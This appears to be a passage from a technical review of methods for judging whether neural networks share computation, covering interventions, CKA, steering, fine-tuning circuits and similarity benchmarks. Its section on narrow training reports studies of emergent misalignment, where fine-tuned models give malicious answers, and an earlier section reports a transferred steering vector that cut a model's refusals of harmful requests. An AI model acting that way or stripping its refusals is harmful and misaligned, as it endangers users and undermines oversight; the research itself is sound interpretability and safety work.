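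An interchange intervention within one network requires a proposed algorithm, and for many tasks nobody has one. Sun and Toneva therefore tried to determine whether two networks follow the same algorithm without describing that algorithm. They define two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition depends on the chosen level of detail, as with Euclid's method.

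Nobody can list every implementation, so their procedure samples some by making the altered variants described earlier. It leaves a network's circuit, the components that determine its answer on the task, unchanged. In each of *n* rounds, the procedure checks whether a variant of network 1 is at least as close to another variant of network 1 as it is to a variant of network 2, then repeats the check starting from network 2. Closeness here means how well a linear map predicts each set of activations from the other. If *s* is the number of checks in which the network's own variant was at least as close, the score is

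1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

If two networks use the same algorithm, their own variants should win about half the time, so *s* is close to *n* and the score is close to 1. If their own variants win every time, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva also tested language models on indirect object identification. Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium solve this task in one way and Pythia models of all sizes solve it in another. The team made 10 variants of each model and compared their activations on 200 sentences. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A score of 0.13 means that a model's activations were closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model in about 94% of checks.

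These results agree with the circuit studies, and scores within Pythia stayed high between models of very different sizes. But the two families also differ in training data and design, which could make each family's variants more similar to each other even if both families used the same algorithm. The permutation networks are better evidence because their designs varied within each algorithm. Two Pythia models also scored unusually high against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can't explain why.

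This method uses interventions only to create the variants, and the final comparison still applies a similarity measure to activations. The two lenders with cut-offs of 600 and 650 would therefore probably score near 1.

Sun and Toneva prove a bound on the distance between two algorithms' sets of implementations, which makes this limitation more precise:

distance ≤ *κ*₁ + *κ*₂ + *d* + 2*ω* + *δ*₁ + *δ*₂ + Δ

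Here *d* is the distance between the two networks' representations, and *κ*₁ and *κ*₂ measure how much implementations of the same algorithm can differ. The other terms cover differences between the networks' outputs (Δ) and the information lost in summarising a circuit by its activations. Even if *d* is 0, the bound can be large when *κ*₁ and *κ*₂ are large. Identical representations are therefore strong evidence of shared computation only if implementations of the same algorithm can differ very little.

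### Steering a large model with a small one

Researchers usually find a steering vector, a direction to add to a model's activations, by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a steering vector from Gemma-2-2B also works in the larger Gemma-2-9B.

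They trained a linear map with a constant term to predict the large model's activations from the small model's, using ten million tokens of text for the base models. They then found steering vectors in the small model, passed them through the map, and added the results to the large model's activations at every token.

One vector came from 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts. A vector of this kind, transferred to the larger model, reduced its refusals of harmful requests about as well as a vector found in the larger model itself. On most of a set of multiple-choice tasks, transferred vectors and those found in the larger model had highly correlated effects on its preference between two answers. The map was trained only to match activations on ordinary text, so it couldn't have learned to produce these effects directly. The result is therefore stronger evidence of shared computation than one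 from a stitch trained on labels.

A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the map's constant term should cancel out. Bello and colleagues' formula adds it anyway, which gives every transferred vector the same extra component.

Another part of their evidence is much weaker. They tried to predict the small model's 16,384 autoencoder directions from the large model's by linear regression, and took an error of about 114 as strong support for a linear relationship. If each direction has length 1, as is usual for autoencoders, the size of the whole matrix is √16,384 = 128. Regression on 3,584 unrelated columns would then leave an error of about

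128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) = 113

so the measured error is what chance would give. Bello's team found much larger errors for random matrices, but that could happen simply because the random matrices had larger entries. Both models' directions were also in arbitrary order, so a failure to match them wouldn't count against the hypothesis either.

The steering results are evidence that the two models have corresponding directions with similar effects. They don't show that the models activate those directions on the same inputs or reach a decision by the same steps. Similarly, adding 100 points to an applicant's credit score would push two lenders towards approval without revealing that their cut-offs differ.

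The two Gemma models also have the same tokenizer and similar training data, and Bello and colleagues leave open whether the transfer works between model families or between models that differ much more in size. They note that Oozeer and colleagues, working at the same time, got mixed or negative results with linear maps of this kind and mainly used a nonlinear map.

### Comparing weights and connections

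Comparing weights could in principle avoid the problem of choosing inputs, because a network's weights and connections determine what it does on every possible input. But different weights can produce the same function, as in Braun's networks. Even reordering a layer's units changes the weight matrices without changing any output.

Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, represent a network as a graph with units as nodes and weights as edges, so reordering the units only relabels the nodes. For the attention layers of Transformers, they use products of the weight matrices, because many pairs of matrices give the same product and hence the same computation.

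A second network takes two of these graphs as input and predicts how similar the corresponding layers' activations would be. The researchers trained it on image classifiers whose similarity they had already measured with CKA, nearest neighbours and three other measures, then tested it on classifiers it had not seen. One version summarises each layer separately. Its predictions had a higher rank correlation with the true scores than those of other methods that do this in three of four settings. A version that processes both graphs together did better.

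The predictions also helped to choose layers for stitching. Each method selected five of 20 possible connections for the researchers to fit, and the new method's choices lost the least accuracy, although it had never been trained on stitching results. Once the graphs have been summarised, each comparison is about 37 times faster than a direct one and uses about one-eleventh of the memory.

This work has two limitations for judging shared computation. The training targets are mostly the similarity scores discussed earlier, so even perfect predictions would have the same faults. And each graph includes only the computation up to the chosen layer, because later weights don't affect that layer's activations. Two networks with the same early layers and opposite readouts would therefore get a perfect predicted similarity. Comparing the later weights too could reveal the difference, but Lin and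 colleagues didn't set out to do that.

### What the chosen inputs can reveal

An intervention tests one variable on the inputs the researcher chose. Suppose we copy credit scores from the lender with a cut-off of 600 into the lender with a cut-off of 650, and count how often the second lender then makes the same decision as the first. If scores are spread evenly from 300 to 850, only 50/550 fall between the cut-offs, so the two lenders agree on about 91% of the swaps, which a researcher might accept as a good match. If none of the test applicants scored between 600 and 650, the agreement would be 100%.

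Testing more applicants at random would estimate the 91% more precisely, but it wouldn't explain the other 9%. A researcher who looked at the failed swaps would see that they all involve scores between 600 and 650, and could then find each lender's cut-off by copying in scores from that range.

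## Base models and their fine-tuned variants

A fine-tuned variant starts with the base model's weights, so every similarity measure gives the two networks its maximum score before fine-tuning begins. A high score afterwards is therefore likely whatever the training did. Suppose that 99% of the variants that still compute their outputs in the same way as the base model score above 0.95, and so do 95% of the variants that compute them differently. The likelihood ratio for a score above 0.95 is then only 1.04, which makes such a score weak evidence of shared computation. A researcher would learn more from finding out what fine-tuning changed.

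### How far the activations move

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else supplies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The researchers picked models from each method that had reached similar accuracy on the new task, then ran them and the starting model on random Wikipedia paragraphs. Representational similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

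These figures come from a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models, so they aren't comparable with ordinary CKA scores. The starting model had also been instruction-tuned already, so neither figure measures the distance from a true base model.

A small example shows why supervised fine-tuning might change a model more than reinforcement learning does, even if both make it always answer correctly. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer removes the wrong one and, in the ideal case, keeps the others in proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence from the original probabilities is then log(1/0.4) = 0.92. If the training examples always use the less common correct answer, supervised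 fine-tuning pushes its probability towards 1, and the divergence approaches log(1/0.1) = 2.30. In the experiments, the training answers for maths and science came from other companies' models. When the team instead used answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

The supervised models also lost much more of their earlier ability on unrelated benchmarks, so the similarity scores agreed with behaviour. In a toy version with handwritten digits, the size of the change in activations explained only 52–55% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the new task explained 96%. That experiment measured activation change as a plain distance rather than with CKA, which might have done better.

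Other studies compare the models layer by layer. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a CKA above 0.98 between the base and fine-tuned versions of the language model OLMo2-32B up to layer 56, with a sharp divergence in the last layers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also finds the largest changes in the later layers, across four models and all its tasks. A layer's activations depend on every weight before it, so differences would tend to grow with depth even if fine-tuning edited all the layers equally. But the long plateau and sharp drop in OLMo2-32B look more like a change in how the model turns its activations into words than a steady accumulation of differences.

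The pattern isn't universal. *PRISM* (2026) compares base models with versions that went through mid-training, an extra stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning. In Granite-3.3, CKA fell most at the output layer, on school maths problems. In LLaMA-3.1 it fell most on ordinary web text, and in Nemotron-H the divergence spread across the later middle layers. Each comparison used 200 prompts, which is few for such wide layers. By the earlier formula, two unrelated layers of 4,096 independent units would score 4,096/(4,096 + 201) = 0.95 on 200 prompts. Real layers have a lower baseline, but differences near the top of the scale are still hard to interpret.

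Fine-tuning can change a layer in an important way even when a reliable estimate of CKA is 0.98. For example, if a layer has 100 directions of equal variance and fine-tuning replaces two of them with unrelated ones, the CKA is 98/100 = 0.98.

### Facts and truthfulness

Researchers have to look at particular abilities to find out what survives fine-tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B with two models fine-tuned from it. One had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other had completed post-training, the full sequence of fine-tuning that produces an assistant. The paper repeats the comparison with Mistral-7B.

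They began with where each model stores facts. The model had to answer TRUE or FALSE to statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France". For each false statement the team had a true one that differed only in its subject, here "The city of Paris is in France". They copied the activation at one layer and one token from the true run into the false run, and measured

log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]

in the patched run. A high value means that the copied activation contained information that the answer depends on. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of the places that matter, which the team averaged over 25 to 487 pairs of statements in each of seven datasets.

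The maps of the base and fully post-trained Llama models had correlations between 0.980 and 0.998. The correlations between the base model and the supervised version were almost the same. Correlations were also above 0.996 on a dataset that contained facts from the fine-tuning data.

The correlations probably overstate the agreement somewhat. The team rounded each map to a coarse scale from 0 to 1 and set the lower half of the range to zero before computing them. This hides differences among the weaker locations. On some datasets, a single location still differed by 0.5 between the models. The sentence template also restricts where the information can be, since the influential positions were always the subject, the object and the last token. Applying the same method to two separately trained models would show how much of the correlation comes from the template.

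Du's team found stronger evidence by intervening on the models' activations. For each model they found a truthfulness direction, a steering vector that contrasts true statements with false ones. Adding it to the activations should push the model's answer towards TRUE, and subtracting it should do the opposite. They measured the effect as the fraction of the maximum possible change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For example, if this difference averages −0.8 on false statements and adding the vector raises it to 0.64, the effect is (0.64 + 0.8)/(1 + 0.8) = 0.8.

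In the fully post-trained model, the base model's direction had effects between 0.66 and 0.90 across six datasets, and the post-trained model's own direction had effects within 0.04 of these. A probe built from the base model's direction classified that model's activations about as well as the post-trained model's own probe did, between 2.3 percentage points worse and 3.8 better.

This nearly meets the definition of shared computation, because the same intervention has the same effect in both models. But the test covered a narrow ability. The prompts gave four worked examples and allowed only two answers, so the result doesn't show how much the direction affects what either model writes in a conversation.

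### An inherited circuit

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examined a longer chain of steps. The models read a list of the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...", and then had to complete "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would succeed 14% of the time.

A Transformer's attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Llama-7B, the team found a circuit of 72 heads that did the task as accurately as the whole model when they fixed every other head's output at its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. One of these, Goat-7B, was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights instead of all the weights.

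| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The 72 heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored almost zero. In the two arithmetic models, the original heads did better than they had in Llama-7B but still scored 9 or 10 points below the whole model. When the team repeated the search in those models, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included most of the original circuit and about a hundred other heads.

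The heads also did the same jobs in each model. Some heads find the position of the right object in the list, others pass that position on, and a final group uses it to fetch the object. The team tested this by running the model on a list where the answer was the third object, then copying the activations of the position heads into a run on a different list where the answer was the first. If these heads encode a position, the model should name the third object in the new list. It did so in many cases, at similar rates in Llama-7B, Vicuna and Goat and at a higher rate in FLoat.

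The team also replaced the outputs of Llama-7B's fetching heads with those from an arithmetic model on the same prompt, which raised Llama-7B to the arithmetic model's accuracy. These heads act almost directly on the output, so the patch may have done little more than supply a better answer. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also improved Llama-7B substantially. This is better evidence that the two models use compatible activations, because Llama-7B still had to use the position to find the object.

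Prakash and colleagues treat every multilayer perceptron (a layer between attention layers that processes each token separately) as part of the circuit in all four models, so their study can't detect changes inside the perceptrons. They also note that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models, so the result may not be typical.

### Strengthening a circuit and breaking it

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small directly on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "John gave the drink to" with the right name. The table shows the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong names as the number of training epochs increased. Before fine-tuning, the difference was about 3.5 in favor of the right name.

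| Passes | Lead in the whole model | Lead in its circuit | Part due to new heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

The original circuit accounted for most of the improvement. New heads contributed about a fifth of the lead after three passes and less than 2% after 100. They performed the same kinds of functions as the old heads. One former backup head, which had taken over only when others failed, now routinely copied the right name. The heads that push against the right answer also got stronger.

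The researchers then trained the model on bad data. In one version, the sentence ended with a random name that hadn't appeared before. After three passes, the model still scored "Mary" slightly above unrelated names, at 21.70 against 21.40 for "Elizabeth", which makes "Mary" only 1.35 times as likely. The heads that normally copy the right name could no longer do so. Most of the changes were in the heads of the original circuit, and the model hadn't built a new mechanism to suppress the right answer. Retraining on correct data restored the original mechanism after very few passes.

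These two experiments start from the same weights and change mainly the same heads, but one produces a model that almost always picks the right name and the other produces a model that barely prefers it. Knowing only that the changes were confined to the inherited circuit is therefore not enough to tell the two models apart.

### New connections

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that earlier studies used tasks the base model could already do, or fine-tuned on general data. Their own experiments used arithmetic tasks on which the base model did poorly. For example, full fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 18.3% to 79.2% on addition and subtraction within 300, and from 18.8% to 91.4% on least common multiples.

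The method scores each connection between components by multiplying two quantities: the difference in activation between a normal prompt and an altered one (for example, with plus changed to minus), and an estimate of how strongly the output depends on that connection. The highest-scoring 5% of connections form the circuit. During fine-tuning, most of the circuit's components stayed the same. The share of connections added or removed, relative to their starting number, was two to three times the share for components. Most of these connections were in the middle layers.

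Some of this difference follows from the method. A component leaves the circuit only when it loses all its connections. If each connection had an independent 30% chance of being removed, a component with five connections would have a 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, chance of disappearing. Components would therefore look much more stable than connections even if fine-tuning had rearranged the network at random.

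Stronger evidence that the changes matter comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues, who gave larger LoRA corrections to the five layers whose connections had changed most. This reached 82.7% on additions and subtractions within 300, compared with 77.5% for five randomly chosen layers, and 92.2% on number sequences, compared with 81.7%. Extra capacity to learn therefore helped more in the most rewired layers than in randomly chosen ones.

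The two circuit studies are less contradictory than they seem. Prakash's team also found about a hundred new heads, and their base model could already do the task about two times in three. It makes sense that fine-tuning would strengthen a procedure that already worked and assemble a new one where none did. Wang, Hu and colleagues did find a circuit in the model before arithmetic fine-tuning that reproduced at least 77.5% of its behaviour by their measure. But that model's answers were mostly wrong, so its circuit is weak evidence about how the fine-tuned model gets the right ones.

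Du and colleagues found that patching a fact's activations from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. The post-trained model can still use the old representations, and it has also developed new ones that the base model can't use. CKA gives the same score in both directions, so it cannot detect this asymmetry. The direction behind refusal also differed between the two models.

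Du's team also tried to explain why base and post-trained models differ in confidence. They compared entropy neurons, an obvious candidate because these last-layer units adjust confidence without changing which word ranks highest. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, so the difference must have another cause, which the team didn't find.

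### Learning when to reason

Reasoning models are variants trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. They solve many problems that their base models get wrong, which might suggest that training gave them new mechanisms. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tests this by trying to build a reasoning model out of a base model.

The method separates the difference between the two models into mechanisms and timing. For each type of reasoning step, the researchers found a vector that makes the base model perform that step when added to its activations. They then trained a classifier on the reasoning model's activations to recognise which type of step should come next. In the combined system, the base model writes the text, and the classifier selects which vector to add and when. If this system performs like the reasoning model, the base model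 already had the mechanisms and lacked only the timing.

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's worked solutions, also changes the mechanisms, because the teacher may reason in ways the base model doesn't. This agrees with Shenfeld's finding that reinforcement learning changed the activations much less than training on supplied answers did.

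The combined system uses the reasoning model to determine what to do next and when, so even a complete success wouldn't mean that the base model makes the same decisions. The base model contributes the ability to carry them out.

Training on written reasoning also doesn't guarantee a particular procedure. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) trained five small networks of the same design on questions that require following a chain of links through a graph. One learned to answer directly, another to write out step-by-step proofs first, and a third to pause before answering. The other two did their intermediate reasoning in their activations instead of in words. All five did similarly well on problems like those in training. The first three, including the one trained on written proofs, relied on shortcuts based on the local structure of the graph and generalised poorly. The two that reasoned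 in their activations developed a step-by-step search that also worked on longer chains. These networks weren't fine-tuned from a shared base model, so the result is only indirect evidence here. Still, two models with the same design and similar scores can differ in the procedure that the written reasoning seems to describe.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone was not enough to cause it.

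Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. Several features for misaligned characters had changed, and one "toxic persona" feature controlled misaligned behaviour most strongly. This feature could also be used to predict whether a model would be misaligned. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

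*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further and argues that the machinery existed before the narrow training. It studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and finds a small set of directions, the persona subspace, that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data have in common. The experiments are as follows:

| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary narrow fine-tuning | 27.7% |
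| Subspace removed from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Subspace removed from the weight updates instead | 26.6% |
| Subspace added to the model without any fine-tuning | up to 45.4% |

The zero in the second row suggests that fine-tuning can't produce the broad effect without these directions, and the last row shows that the model can already respond to them before fine-tuning. The 45.4% rate is higher than the rate from fine-tuning, so the strongest doses may push activations outside their normal range and activate pathways the fine-tuned model doesn't use. The removal experiment is less affected by this problem, but it covers only one model.

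*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that narrow fine-tuning can degrade a model's range of characters and blur the differences between them, rather than only changing which character it plays. It offers behavioural evidence and an analysis of Qwen3-235B. A change of character and a collapse could occur together, and if the collapse is large, a comparison that tests only for a shift towards a darker character would miss part of what fine-tuning did.

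Fine-tuning causes small internal changes by most measures. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), only 7–27% of autoencoder features changed under either harmful or harmless fine-tuning, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger in every model, while features for empathy and for the assistant's own identity became weaker. This pattern was clearest in the middle layers, while the later layers mostly changed in features for the structure of the output. The layers where CKA falls most may therefore not be the best place to look for the cause of a behaviour change.

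### Finding a small change

An ordinary crosscoder is biased towards shared features, which makes small changes hard to find. If fine-tuning shifts the activations and the squared length of the shift is 0.1% of theirs, a feature for the shift improves the reconstruction by at most 0.1%.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore made the shift a training target of its own. Let *a* be the base model's activations and *b* the fine-tuned model's. Besides reconstructing each of them, the crosscoder has to make

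‖(*b* − *a*) − (*W*_ft − *W*_base)*z*‖²

small, where *W*_base and *W*_ft hold each feature's direction in the two models and *z* contains the feature activations. Only the 80% of features not reserved as shared may contribute to this term. The full shift is now the target, however small it is next to the activations. The training text also includes responses written by each model, so that the inputs contain passages where the two models behave differently.

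The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, one had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and another had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Others had emergent misalignment. For each model, they steered with the three features that had the most lopsided directions. Delta-Crosscoder found at least one feature that controlled the new behaviour in each of the ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features did so in six.

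The steering also worked in the base models. One fine-tuned model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake. The base model rejected the claim when asked, but accepted it once the researchers added the feature's direction. Likewise, the misalignment direction produced harmful answers in models without the harmful training. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the ability was already present but normally inactive.

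That conclusion is stronger for misalignment than for the cake or cat cases. Steering the base model with the cat feature made it talk about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. The base model evidently had a direction for animals, but the preference for cats seems to have depended on something that fine-tuning added. In the cake case, adding the direction could supply the false claim, as if the researchers had put it in the prompt.

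To check for false discoveries, the team applied the method to two identical copies of a Llama model. Every feature had nearly equal directions in both copies (relative lengths ranged from 0.492 to 0.506, where 0.5 means equal). This is an easy test, because the difference between identical activations is always zero. Comparing a model with a variant fine-tuned on harmless general text would be a harder and more informative test, since it would show how often the method finds a striking feature when nothing important has changed.

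### When the decision is inherited too

Whether a small edit changes a model's decision depends more on the edit's direction than its size. Suppose a model chooses option A over B when its activations have a positive component along some readout direction, and that this component is normally distributed across prompts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the activation vector has a length of 100, and that fine-tuning adds the same vector of length 1 to it on every prompt. If the added vector points along the readout direction, the component shifts by 1 on every prompt and about 34% of the choices change. If it points in a random direction in a layer of 4,096 units, the component typically shifts by 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016 and only about 0.6% of the choices change.

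CKA and RSA on Euclidean distances can't distinguish these cases from each other or from no change at all, because adding the same vector on every prompt changes neither measure. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* measures the shift in the average representation separately, and found that it stayed below 1.0 for most layers but rose above 12 in the last five. Researchers who compare a base model with its variants should report this shift along with CKA, though its size doesn't show how much of it lies along a direction that matters.

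Random edits to the weights would rarely do much harm, but training changes them in whatever way reduces the error on the training examples. If an existing direction, such as one representing a persona, already changes the output as required, strengthening it may be the easiest way to reduce that error. That would explain how training on a narrow subject can have broad effects, because the same direction also influences answers to many unrelated questions.

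Changing which inherited parts a model uses can matter as much as changing the parts themselves. A lender's program, for example, might have a strict scoring routine, a lenient one, and a switch that selects the lenient routine for existing customers. Suppose an update sets the switch to lenient for everyone but leaves both routines unchanged. Copying either routine between the versions then works perfectly, and forcing the switch to strict or lenient has the same effect in both. But the two versions treat new customers differently, and a researcher would discover this only by recording the switch's setting for the same applicants in both.

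Steering experiments set a direction's activation artificially, so, as with the two Gemma models, they don't measure how often each model activates the direction by itself. The persona studies suggest that fine-tuning changed this frequency. A more useful comparison would be to run both models on the same prompts without intervention, record how strongly each activates the direction, and then copy the variant's value into the base model to see whether the base model makes the same choice as the variant.

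Inherited machinery gives the strongest evidence of an inherited decision procedure when the base model already performed the task well, the fine-tuning had little to do with that task, and interventions transfer in both directions on the relevant kind of prompts. Du's truthfulness results come closest to meeting these conditions, although the published transfer tests run mostly from the base model to its descendants. Prakash's circuit partly meets the first condition. The evidence is weak after distillation from another model, or when training rewarded a different choice in the situation being studied.

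A decision procedure with many steps survives fine-tuning intact only if every step does. If a procedure has 20 steps and each has an independent 95% chance of surviving unchanged, the chance that all 20 survive is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real steps aren't independent, and changing one may not alter the decision. Still, a researcher who finds three of the 20 steps intact has tested only a small part of the procedure. The step that fine-tuning was meant to change is the one to check first.

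## Whether models with similar representations answer and decide alike

Researchers can also test a similarity measure by computing it for many pairs of models and checking whether the pairs with high scores give the same answers. This shows how well the score predicts behaviour, but not how a model reaches an answer.

### Grading the measures against behaviour

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, tested whether networks with similar representations give similar answers, using 19 image networks and 20 datasets. For each dataset, they recorded the activations of a layer near each network's output and trained a new linear readout on them. They then scored every pair of networks on how similar their representations were and on how similarly they answered (for instance, whether they misclassified the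 same images). The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear regression from one network's activations to the other's, and 0.22 for CCA.

CKA and Procrustes distance probably did well partly because of the choice of networks. The set included untrained versions of several designs, which answer very differently from trained networks. If four of the 19 were untrained, 60 of the 171 pairs would combine a trained network with an untrained one. A measure could get a good correlation by rating those pairs as dissimilar, even if it couldn't rank pairs of trained networks. The three measures that tracked behaviour best were also the best at separating trained from untrained networks. The answers also came from the new readouts, not the networks' own output layers, so the study tests whether similar activations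 allow similar answers.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a measure gives higher scores to pairs of image networks that have the same design and training method. RSA and linear CKA did very well, separating same-family from different-family pairs by 3.95 and 3.91 standard deviations. The test is useful for identifying how a network was built. But Bo's team found that answers barely distinguish convolutional networks from Transformers (a gap of 0.61 at most), so a measure can pass Wu's test by detecting differences that hardly affect behaviour.

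*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of untrained networks. The benchmark applies six tests to 24 measures, and two of the tests use groups of ten networks that differ only in their random seed. One test correlates the similarity of each pair's representations with the difference in their accuracy, and the other correlates it with the difference between their output probabilities on individual inputs. The table gives results for BERT on film reviews and for an 18-layer residual network on photographs. A positive number means that pairs with more similar representations tended to behave more similarly.

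| Measure | BERT, accuracy | BERT, outputs | Image network, accuracy | Image network, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Procrustes distance | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.11 | 0.36 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.02 | 0.13 |

For BERT, most measures predicted differences in individual outputs much better than differences in accuracy. This makes sense, because two classifiers can both be 90% accurate and fail on different sentences. Still, a rank correlation of 0.48 accounts for only about 23% of the variation in ranks. The figures are also imprecise, because ten networks make only 45 pairs and each network appears in nine of them. No measure was best for every type of data. Over all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

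Another test in the benchmark comes closer to checking whether two networks use the same procedure. It adds a clue to the correct label to the training data, with the clue's reliability varying between groups of networks. It then checks whether networks from the same group score as more similar than networks from different groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. CKA scored 1.00 for the image network and 0.38 for BERT. The best of the 24 measures reached only 0.64 for BERT. At least in this example, the measures often couldn't distinguish language models that had learned to rely on the clue from models that hadn't.

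The link between similarity and behaviour also varies with the inputs. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 image models on 23 datasets. On images from a single domain, pairs with a high CKA usually had similar accuracy, and no two dissimilar models both did very well. On ImageNet, which mixes many kinds of object, CKA correlated only weakly with similarity in accuracy, and many pairs reached high accuracy with a low CKA. On specialised images such as medical scans, the correlation was weak or absent.

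Ciernik's team suggests that models can succeed with different strategies on mixed photographs, which contain many usable cues such as the background, but have fewer options when the categories are closely related. The ranking of model pairs by CKA carried over fairly well from one dataset to another, with an average correlation of 0.76. But CKA may predict behaviour on one dataset and not on the next.

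### Sixteen language models and 800 problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems to 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. There were 200 problems each on school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday common sense. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the problem, before it wrote an answer, and computed linear CKA between models. The main results are averages over all 91 pairs among 14 of the models.

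| Condition | CKA | Compared with | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 | Problems that at least 10 solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 | Layers after the decision | 0.274 |
| Problems where the two models gave different answers | 0.951 | Problems where they gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 | Trained models | 0.612 |

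Usama and Chang conclude that language models converge on how they encode a problem but not on how they reason about it. If this is right, a high similarity score between two models' early layers would be poor evidence that the models will answer alike.

There were 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones, too few inputs for the many models whose layers are thousands of units wide. As in the *PRISM* comparisons, this makes a score of 0.897 hard to interpret. The two groups are almost the same size, so size alone can't explain the gap between them. The gap also appeared in mutual nearest neighbours (0.645 for hard problems and 0.584 for easy ones), where chance level is only about 0.02. This is better evidence, although the paper gives the same two numbers for five neighbours and for ten, which suggests a reporting error.

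Breaking the result down by subject weakens it. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics the result was reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The four gaps average about 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all the problems are pooled. Part of the overall gap may therefore come from the mix of subjects in each group, since any model will separate arithmetic problems from questions about folklore.

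To explain the mathematics result, Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, whereas the other subjects allow several routes to the answer. They acknowledge that they thought of this after seeing the result and haven't tested it. Their explanation resembles Ciernik's for images. Usama and Chang also found that the models' attention was more evenly spread over the prompt on hard problems (absolute correlations of 0.41 to 0.48), which could make different models' activations more alike. However, longer prompts allow attention to spread further, so prompt length could explain some of this.

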